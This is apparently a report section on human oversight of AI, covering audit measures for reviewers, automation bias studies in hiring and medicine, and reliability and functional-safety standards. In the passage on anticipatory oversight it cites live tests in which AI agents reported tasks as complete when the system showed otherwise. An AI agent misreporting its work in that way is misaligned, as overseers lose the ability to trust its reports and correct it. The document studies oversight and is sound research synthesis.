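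*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) turns the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues into questions an auditor can ask about a single action, such as whether the reviewer could have stopped it and whether she could inspect its inputs and consequences before deciding. Auditors should answer these questions from records of what the system did, because a policy document shows only what was supposed to happen. The same work cautions that Sterz and colleagues did not empirically validate the conditions as a universal test.

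*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) pairs each requirement for real review with a measure that an auditor can use. The measure for competence is the share of planted faults that reviewers catch without help. The measure for time is how long reviewers typically take compared with how long they have. Another measure compares how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is wrong, on the principle that someone who never overrides a machine with known errors is not reviewing it.

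A lack of overrides suggests poor review only if the reviewer has seen enough cases for errors to be likely. If a program errs in 1 percent of cases, a perfect reviewer would confirm 300 in a row only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so such a record is suspicious. If the program errs once in 10,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer would have that record about 97 percent of the time. Auditors can avoid this problem by planting faults, because they decide how many to include. The planted faults must resemble real ones and must not take effect if the reviewer misses them.

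Intentions are harder to audit than time or authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers may be unable to stop ill-intentioned overseers, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of behaviour with questionnaires for drivers of partly automated cars. Using both is sensible because a driver can feel in control when she isn't.

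Even with good measurements, the law needs a line between enough control and too little, and both accounts describe control as a matter of degree. Sterz and colleagues call an overseer effective if she is effective enough for her context, but they don't say how much that is. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave it to a detailed study of each setting. This gap doesn't rule out a legal limit. Legislators could set blood alcohol limits for drivers, even though drunkenness comes in degrees, because they could measure blood alcohol and had evidence of how the danger grows with it.

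*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes measuring oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A regulator could set a limit on that basis where errors are frequent, but where they are rare, there are too few harms to count and the regulator has to rely on the conditions instead. The expert in the benefits office knows everything she needs to but prevents no harm, so the regulator should set a minimum for each condition rather than add them up into one score.

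Designers often try to give overseers epistemic access by having the system explain its outputs, but an explanation can make people trust a system more without helping them understand it. Sterz and colleagues claim only that explanations "arguably" help, and they describe the benefits of training and of displaying confidence scores as inconsistent. If the wolf program's explanation pointed to the snow, an overseer would learn when to distrust its answer, but a fluent paragraph about the shape of the animal's ears might only reassure her.

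An organisation can test for the difference by asking overseers to predict what the system will do in a new case, such as a husky in the snow. It can also have them record their own judgement before they see the system's. Sterz and colleagues favour such independent thinking to keep the output from influencing the overseer, but note that people accept a system less readily when it forces them to think first.

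### Control set in advance

Both accounts are harder to apply to AI agents because agents take many small actions, few of which look important. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to combine the two traditions for such agents (two of them, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, also worked on the four conditions). Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. If she approved each action, the agent would save her little time, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she would find some harms too late.

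Suppose an AI agent declines meetings for an academic who supervises students. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a scheduling conflict. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them, and she would be appalled to learn that she had neglected their supervision. There is no single refusal she should have overridden. The agent tracked her *proximal* reasons, which concern the action at hand, but not her *distal* reasons, which are her broader plans, values and commitments.

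Baum and colleagues want her to write these down beforehand in a "normative agenda". It sets out what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. This supplements live intervention, because the agenda determines when the agent must call her in.

The agenda also bears on whose reasons a system should track. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, identified an ambiguity in the original account. As Baum and colleagues present his argument, a system should track the reasons that count for or against an action, whether or not they motivate the person in charge. But if such reasons apply to everybody, tracking them does not show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the agenda contains reasons that apply to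 its owner because of her roles. For example, she has a duty to make time for these students because she supervises them.

The reply works for a research leader with one agent. Baum and colleagues do not extend it to agents that negotiate with one another, people who share oversight, or an institution in charge of a system. It therefore mostly does not cover hospitals and benefits offices, where many high-stakes decisions happen.

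Written agendas can also create an illusion of control, since an organisation could produce agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues admit that their framework cannot prevent this and claim only that it makes the pretence easier to identify. They reject, for example, a system that produces a million correct justifications that no human can read. The records also have to be independent of the agent. Baum and colleagues cite live tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the underlying system showed otherwise. An overseer who read only the agents' reports would have missed this.

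Baum and colleagues conclude that if current agents cannot meet these demands, organisations should postpone high-risk uses rather than lower the standard. They do not claim that the AI Act always requires the same, because Article 14 ties the necessary oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

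## Whether overseers catch the system's errors

An overseer with the knowledge, authority and time she needs may still fail to correct a system. She may tend to follow automated outputs without checking them, or despite contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. She may also tend to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, which is called algorithm aversion.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias leads people both to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The effect varies with the task, the screen design and how accountable people are for their decisions. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of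 cases, and in 10 percent the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

People may reject a system's good advice more often than they accept its bad advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which examines when people delegate questions to a computer, cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more often than over-reliance, though context mattered a great deal.

### Hits and false alarms

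Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, measures both mistakes. If the signal is an error by the system, an overseer has two rates:

- hit rate = wrong outputs she rejects ÷ all wrong outputs
- false-alarm rate = right outputs she rejects ÷ all right outputs

Suppose a program produces 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and five overseers review the same set.

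| Overseer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 900 | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 450 | 50% | 50% |
| Careful | 80 | 90 | 80% | 10% |
| Careful but suspicious | 95 | 288 | 95% | 32% |

Overseers who can tell wrong outputs from right ones reject the wrong ones at a higher rate. The first three overseers reject both at the same rate. Hit rate, the share of wrong outputs an overseer rejects, does not measure this ability on its own, because an overseer who rejects everything would have the highest hit rate.

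The last two overseers are equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. The usual measure of this ability is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both have a d′ of about 2.1, while the coin-tosser's is 0. The suspicious overseer needs less evidence before she rejects an output. This caution may be right if a wrong output could kill someone, but wasteful if it would only misfile a letter. A warning that makes people distrust a system may therefore raise their hit rate without making them better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

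An overseer who catches a wrong output may still replace it with another wrong one. Measuring how often overseers catch or correct errors requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so much of the evidence on overseers comes from experiments in which researchers planted the errors themselves.

### Whether a person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The paper combined the results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

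On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). There was a loss on tasks in which people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), and a gain on tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain (g = 0.19) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

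In one of the experiments, people worked on different tasks with AI of the same accuracy. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, and people did so with 55 percent. Together they reached 69 percent, less than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent, and the two together scored 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

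This complicates the case for human oversight. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is how many overseers work. Organisations often introduce a system because it outperforms their staff, and in those conditions the final human decision tended to lower performance. However, the finding is about average performance, and an accuracy score gives no extra weight to a rare output that would kill someone. An overseer who stops that output may still be worth having even if she makes many small mistakes.

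The average may not be stable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. A later synthesis by the same three researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests that the loss persists. They had AI agents search for studies, select them and extract their results, and they plan to keep updating the analysis. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none included in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

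The new synthesis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier synthesis had only three such experiments, too few to tell. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, since studies that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. They checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so they may have missed some of the agents' errors. Still, two largely separate bodies of research agree on the main result, so a few odd experiments are unlikely to explain it.

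### Biased advice on hiring and lending

Average performance does not show whether people notice a particular fault. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested this for discrimination in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers, most of them from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

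The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The professionals earned money based on how well one of the applicants they chose had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fault was therefore a consistent bias in the advice, with no fixed share of wrong answers. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

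The warning made no visible difference, because participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among those using the fair AI, while those using the generic AI discriminated against both women and Italians. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. In signal detection terms, participants rejected a great deal of advice, but they rejected sound and slanted advice at about the same rate. This probably reduced the effect of the AI's bias, but it would have reduced the effect of good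 advice equally. An auditor who looked only at how often participants overrode the AI would have concluded that they were active, independent reviewers.

In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer instructions on when to override the system. They also rarely learned whether their decisions had been right. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from a University of Washington experiment, in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 kinds of job and copied the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations, even when the bias was moderate.

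### Doctors and wrong suggestions

In medicine, researchers can often establish the right answer and so measure the effect of wrong advice more exactly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest example. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

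| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures also give rough rates at which radiologists rejected wrong suggestions (hits) and correct ones (false alarms). A radiologist who misrated a mammogram after a correct suggestion must have rejected it, so the inexperienced group's false-alarm rate was about 20 percent. Its hit rate was at least 20 percent, since some readers may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating. The inexperienced radiologists may therefore hardly have distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones. The very experienced radiologists did distinguish them, with a hit rate of at least 45 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 18 percent, but they still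 misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support made them less accurate than they were unaided. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

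Doctors can also gain little from having a better system at hand. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave fifty physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All had their usual reference works, and a randomly chosen group also had access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with the model scored a median of 76 percent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be chance, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The scores do not show whether the doctors saw the model's good answers and dismissed them, or never got such answers out of it.

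### Breast screening in Sweden

The most favourable evidence also comes from mammography. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image.

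The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last round. Screening either missed these cancers or took place before they could be seen. Here the signal is a cancer, so the hit rate (called sensitivity in medicine) is the share of cancers that screening finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy women it flags.

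| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The radiologists' hit rate rose while their false-alarm rate stayed the same, so they got better at telling cancers from healthy tissue rather than just becoming more suspicious. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in the trial's earlier results, radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do and screening detected 29 percent more cancers.

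Some press reports claimed more than the data support. ecancer, an oncology news site, wrote that AI-supported screening reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12 percent. That is the difference between 1.55 and 1.76, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the new arrangement was not more than 20 percent worse, and they did, but they did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

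Several features of the Swedish arrangement probably help explain why its results were so different from those of Dratsch's experiment, where radiologists also read mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be a machine. The AI determined how much human attention each image got and marked places for the radiologist to check, rather than proposing a final answer for her to confirm. She could check a mark mostly by looking at the image. At least one specialist still read every image, including those with low scores, and knew how to do this work without the AI. A similar division of labour did well in *AutoAnalysis*. The AI's suggestions may also have been better than the ones Dratsch and colleagues made up. The trial tested all these features together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

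MASAI is strong evidence that a well-designed combination of AI and radiologists can outperform two radiologists, but it offers little evidence of what the radiologists added or how often they caught the AI's errors. No group used the AI alone, and the published rates combine the errors of people and machine. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* noted that no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had yet reported results, so it is uncertain how well the arrangement would work in other countries or with other software.

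Overseers elsewhere have caught errors more directly. A researcher's article in The Parliament Magazine mentions British child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, and people who intervened when their self-driving car was getting into danger. The staff could presumably compare the advice with a family's history and their own visits.

### Whether skill fades

Radiologists who can read a mammogram without help are useful overseers, but they may lose that skill if AI does more of the reading. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of skill loss at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen,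 and used it on some days but not others.

The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software, by doctors who had worked both before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

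If the software caused the drop, it is worrying, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the help become less motivated and focused when it is switched off. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and it might be easier to reverse.

But the workload and the patients also changed. In January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, and the centres took patients from the waiting list instead. They carried out almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, with and without AI) as in the first. The patients were also slightly younger and more often men, differences the researchers adjusted for. But the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the searching happens, so they could not tell whether busier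 doctors were simply working faster.

The examinations done with the software add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, a smaller share than they had found without any software a few months earlier. Doctors may have become so much less attentive that they missed more adenomas even with the software's help, or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The difference may also have been due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after adjustment.

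Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to an examination without AI. She also notes that the Polish detection rates were low by American standards, so the result may not apply to American doctors, who now have a target of 35 percent.

Another observational study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at a single centre from 2021 to 2023, with the software installed in half of the examination rooms, and compared 4,712 patients matched by their characteristics. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas beforehand maintained a higher rate in rooms without the software, and weaker ones stayed about the same. The researchers think some of the doctors may have learned from the software's marks. This study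 ran for much longer than the Polish one but has the same basic weakness, because doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. In a later letter, *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers acknowledge that studies of the question differ too much in length, patients and method to settle it. A randomised trial could assign some doctors to use the software and others never to use it, then compare how both groups perform without it.

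### What helps overseers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, provides the best direct evidence for a countermeasure. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About half the physicians saw only the recommendations, while the others also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case. This additional information raised scores by 7.6 percentage points, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

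The traffic light is promising because it directs attention to the cases most likely to be wrong, much as the risk score did in Sweden. The rating came from averaging the outputs of three other language models. But these models may share some of ChatGPT's mistakes, in which case the light would be green when a doctor needed a warning. The trial does not show whether the effect came from the traffic light or the general accuracy figure. Its single overall score also does not show whether doctors rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both.

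All of the physicians in the trial had been trained in AI, but those without the nudge still had room to improve. Experience in the task helped the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, though not enough, and an employer can't provide years of practice in a course. In an experiment described in the Parliament Magazine article, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations even after several rounds with it and an explanation of how it worked. Training may help more when people find out afterwards which decisions were wrong. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment said they rarely found out.

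The evidence that explanations help overseers catch errors is mixed. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected how well people and AI did together. In 2026 they found that people gained more from AI when it provided explanations, but the gain was measured against people working alone and does not show that they caught more errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Participants in the European experiment could see how much each characteristic counted towards an applicant's grade, including a minus for being a woman, and were still swayed. An explanation can help overseers catch a fault only if they recognise it as a fault and feel entitled to act on it.

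Overseers who record their own judgement before seeing the system's output, as Sterz and colleagues recommend, can compare the two. The European experiment included a weak version of this, in which participants stated which characteristics they preferred in applicants before they saw any advice. Their choices still moved towards the AI's recommendations. This is little evidence against judging each case first, because stating a general preference does not commit anyone to a particular applicant.

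Planted errors let auditors measure the hit rate, but it is more speculative that they would help overseers catch more errors. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage partly to keep screeners alert, and planted errors might do the same for overseers of AI. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment began with ten correct suggestions in a row. An early, visible mistake might have made them more careful, but the experiment did not test that. Planted errors could also make overseers reject more outputs overall, including correct ones, so an organisation that uses them should track false alarms as well.

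The justification for limiting workload is also indirect. People defer to a system more when its output is hard to verify, and lack of time makes verification harder. MASAI reduced the workload and improved detection, but it also changed the method of reading, so it cannot isolate the effect of a lighter workload.

Of these measures, the traffic light has the strongest experimental support, though it comes from one trial. Explanations have been studied most, but with the least consistent results. There are good reasons for judging first, planting errors and limiting workload, but much less evidence that they work.

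### From the laboratory to daily work

Because researchers control who receives wrong advice, an experiment can establish that it causes wrong decisions, but not how often this happens at work. In the trial of the traffic light, half of the cases contained an error, and in Dratsch's experiment almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong. A product with such a high error rate would probably not stay in use for long. Participants who see frequent errors may become suspicious, while people whose system rarely fails may stop checking it, so overseers could well perform worse at work than in these experiments.

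Overseers could also perform better in practice than in experiments. In many experiments, mistakes harm nobody, and participants work alone from a written summary. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, order a test or call a colleague. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models for diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. The study instead tested spoken consultations in which the AI made suggestions while the doctor was still gathering information, which is more realistic but still a simulation.

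Evidence from actual clinics is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' information for specialists. The researchers checked whether the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. A classification program could not distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and history-taking, diagnosis and treatment plans looked much the same in both groups. This is some reassurance against blind copying. But the result could also have occurred if doctors carefully checked good material, ignored it, or would have written the same thing anyway, and the comparison does not measure how many errors they caught.

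To measure whether overseers catch the system's errors in daily work, somebody has to find out what the right decision was. In breast screening, this took two years of waiting for cancers to appear. In hiring, it may be impossible, because an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

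## How a reliability requirement is written

Nobody can count a system's errors without first stating what it should have done. Engineers build that statement into their definition of reliability, which is the ability to perform as required, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. The last part matters because small chances of failure add up. If each use fails independently with probability p, the probability of n uses without a failure is

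R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

A triage tool, for example, reads the notes and measurements of patients arriving at an emergency department and labels each patient "see now" or "can wait". If it crashes for one patient in 10,000 and the hospital sees 200 patients a day, the chance of a day without a crash is 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent, but the chance of a year without a crash is below 0.1 percent.

People often use "reliable" for several neighbouring properties, each of which the tool could lack in its own way.

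| Property | What it describes | How the triage tool could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of outputs that are right | It labels one patient in eight wrongly |
| Robustness | Performance when inputs or conditions differ from those expected | It goes wrong when a nurse uses unfamiliar abbreviations |
| Calibration | Whether stated probabilities match what happens | Of the patients it gives a 20 percent risk of a heart attack, 40 percent have one |
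| Availability | The share of time the system is ready for use | It is offline every Sunday night |
| Safety | Freedom from risks that people do not tolerate | Its specification lets young patients with chest pain wait, and it follows the specification perfectly |

The tool in the last row is reliable but unsafe. A tool that crashes every day is unreliable, but it may do little harm if the crashes are always visible and a nurse takes over at once.

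A system can also be accurate on average but unreliable for one hospital. If ten hospitals of equal size use the tool, and it labels 96 percent of patients correctly in nine of them but 70 percent in the tenth, its overall accuracy is still 93.4 percent. The tenth hospital has a reliability problem in the strict sense if the manufacturer's claim covers all ten hospitals, because the tool does not meet that claim. If the claim excludes hospitals that keep their notes in the tenth one's style, the tool only lacks robustness, and the tenth hospital should not have bought it.

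### The parts of a checkable requirement

A tester cannot check a requirement like "The system shall be accurate" because it doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or how much is enough. Many published requirements are about as general. Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, write that stakeholders "must ensure the integration of human oversight and control mechanisms into AI systems", but give no measure or threshold. They kept their overall requirements general because the right details depend on the application, the risk and the people affected. Someone still has to supply those details before a product can be certified. The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. McCormack and Bendechache note that providers of these systems must document their metrics and thresholds, including accuracy for specific groups of people.

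For the triage tool, a checkable version could look like this. The figures are invented.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Function | Label each patient "see now" or "can wait" within 30 seconds of registration |
| Operating conditions | Patients aged 18 or over, in the hospitals listed, with pulse, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen measured in the past 15 minutes; one named software version |
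| Measure | Missed patients: the share of urgent patients labelled "can wait". False alarms: the share of other patients labelled "see now". Two senior doctors decide afterwards who was urgent, without seeing the label |
| Threshold | At most 2 percent missed and 25 percent false alarms, in every period of 12 months |
| Confidence level | 95 percent for each threshold |
| Subgroups | At most 4 percent missed in each hospital, among women, among men, among patients over 75 and among those who need an interpreter |
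| Outside the conditions | Give no label, state the reason on the screen and alert a nurse, who assesses the patient by hand |

The requirement does not use accuracy as its measure because most patients are not urgent. If 5 in 100 are urgent, a tool that tells everyone to wait is 95 percent accurate but misses every urgent patient. The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, because a tool that labelled everyone "see now" would miss no urgent patients but would be useless for deciding whom to see first.

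The confidence level limits the chance that a tool passes by luck. A tool with a true miss rate of 3 percent might miss only 1 percent of the patients in a small test. At a confidence level of 95 percent, the test must be large enough and strict enough that a tool whose true miss rate is over the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. Subgroups contain fewer patients, so their results are less certain. The invented requirement gives them a looser limit for this reason, though patients who need an interpreter could reasonably object to it.

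The requirement in the last row is the hardest to meet because the tool must first detect that it is outside its operating conditions. It can easily detect a missing blood pressure reading, but it may have no way of detecting a new disease whose early symptoms look harmless.

### How safety engineers set targets

Engineers of chemical plants, presses and railways had to set reliability requirements long before AI. They start with how often a harm can be tolerated and work out how often the safety system may fail. Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach bursting point once every five years without a relief system, and the company tolerates a burst at most once in 10,000 years. The relief system may then fail on at most (1/10,000) ÷ (1/5) = 0.0005 of the occasions when it is needed.

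IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one scale for systems needed at most once a year and another for those needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of a dangerous failure each time the system has to act | Dangerous failures per hour of frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
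| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The relief system needs safety integrity level (SIL) 3. Only dangerous failures count toward the SIL, so a valve that opens when it isn't needed may ruin a day's production without affecting the system's rating.

The triage tool would fall far outside the SIL scale. With 200 patients a day, of whom 10 are urgent, a miss rate of 2 percent means one missed urgent patient every five days, or about 0.008 an hour. If each miss counted as a dangerous failure, that rate would be more than 800 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

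IEC 61508 also has a more basic mismatch with learned components, because it presupposes a specification and they acquire their behaviour from examples. Its failure ranges apply most naturally to hardware, which breaks at random and at rates that engineers can estimate. Software fails systematically, in that the same input produces the same fault until somebody changes the design. The standard therefore mainly prescribes how to specify, write, review and test software, more strictly at higher levels. Nobody can write a complete specification of what makes a patient look urgent.

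The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that the numbers a neural network learns from data are often too complex for anyone to understand and verify. Training can also favour common cases at the expense of rare, critical ones. If the system keeps learning in use, its behaviour drifts away from what the testers examined. Some safety standards forbid the use of AI altogether.

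TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known methods reduced the risk enough when the report came out. One product can contain technology from several classes, since the code libraries a neural network runs on may belong to Class I while the network itself belongs to Class II or III.

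Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, agrees that the techniques of IEC 61508 cannot deal with software whose inner workings are hard to analyse, and adds that experts still dispute whether statistical evaluation is an acceptable substitute. He also criticises TR 5469 for describing AI as a store of knowledge that other software consults for predictions. This description does not fit NASA's experiments with a modified F-15 fighter, in which a neural network adjusted the commands to the aircraft's controls as part of a continuous feedback loop. The objection is sound but limited because, as Ladkin acknowledges, the technical report gives prediction only as an example of an output.

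Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by enclosing the learned component in a conventional safety system. If a neural network steers a warehouse robot, a laser scanner can cut the power whenever someone comes within a metre. Only the scanner then has to meet the integrity level. This works only where a simple device can detect the danger. No such device can tell whether a patient who has been told to wait is having a heart attack, so the triage tool's own output has to be reliable enough.

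Opinions also differ on systems below SIL 1. According to Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, some people would regulate them only lightly. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, is wary of developers who feed in data and are satisfied when the system behaves well. He would still ask how they manage their requirements and software versions, and would want solid proof that the concept works.

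### Hazards without a fault

A triage tool can harm a patient even when no part of it has broken and its code has no mistakes. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". These hazards come from the limits of a design, such as a camera that cannot see through fog, or from misuse that the designers could have foreseen. The standard classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must make the known hazardous situations safe and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The Tempe crash is an example of such a hazard, because the car's sensors were working but its designers had not provided for the pedestrian it hit.

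A further document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), covers AI in cars. It describes the evidence developers need to argue that the whole system is safe, and how to apply ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in vehicle electronics, to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard.

Outside road vehicles, developers are still waiting for firm rules, since TR 5469 contains only guidance. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, because, according to BSI, existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. According to the scope in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will contain requirements for developers to use alongside existing safety standards, so it will not replace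 IEC 61508. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

### Consistency over repeated runs

Agents built on language models complicate reliability requirements because the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on another. Developers can switch off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, but small differences in rounding and server load can still change the result.

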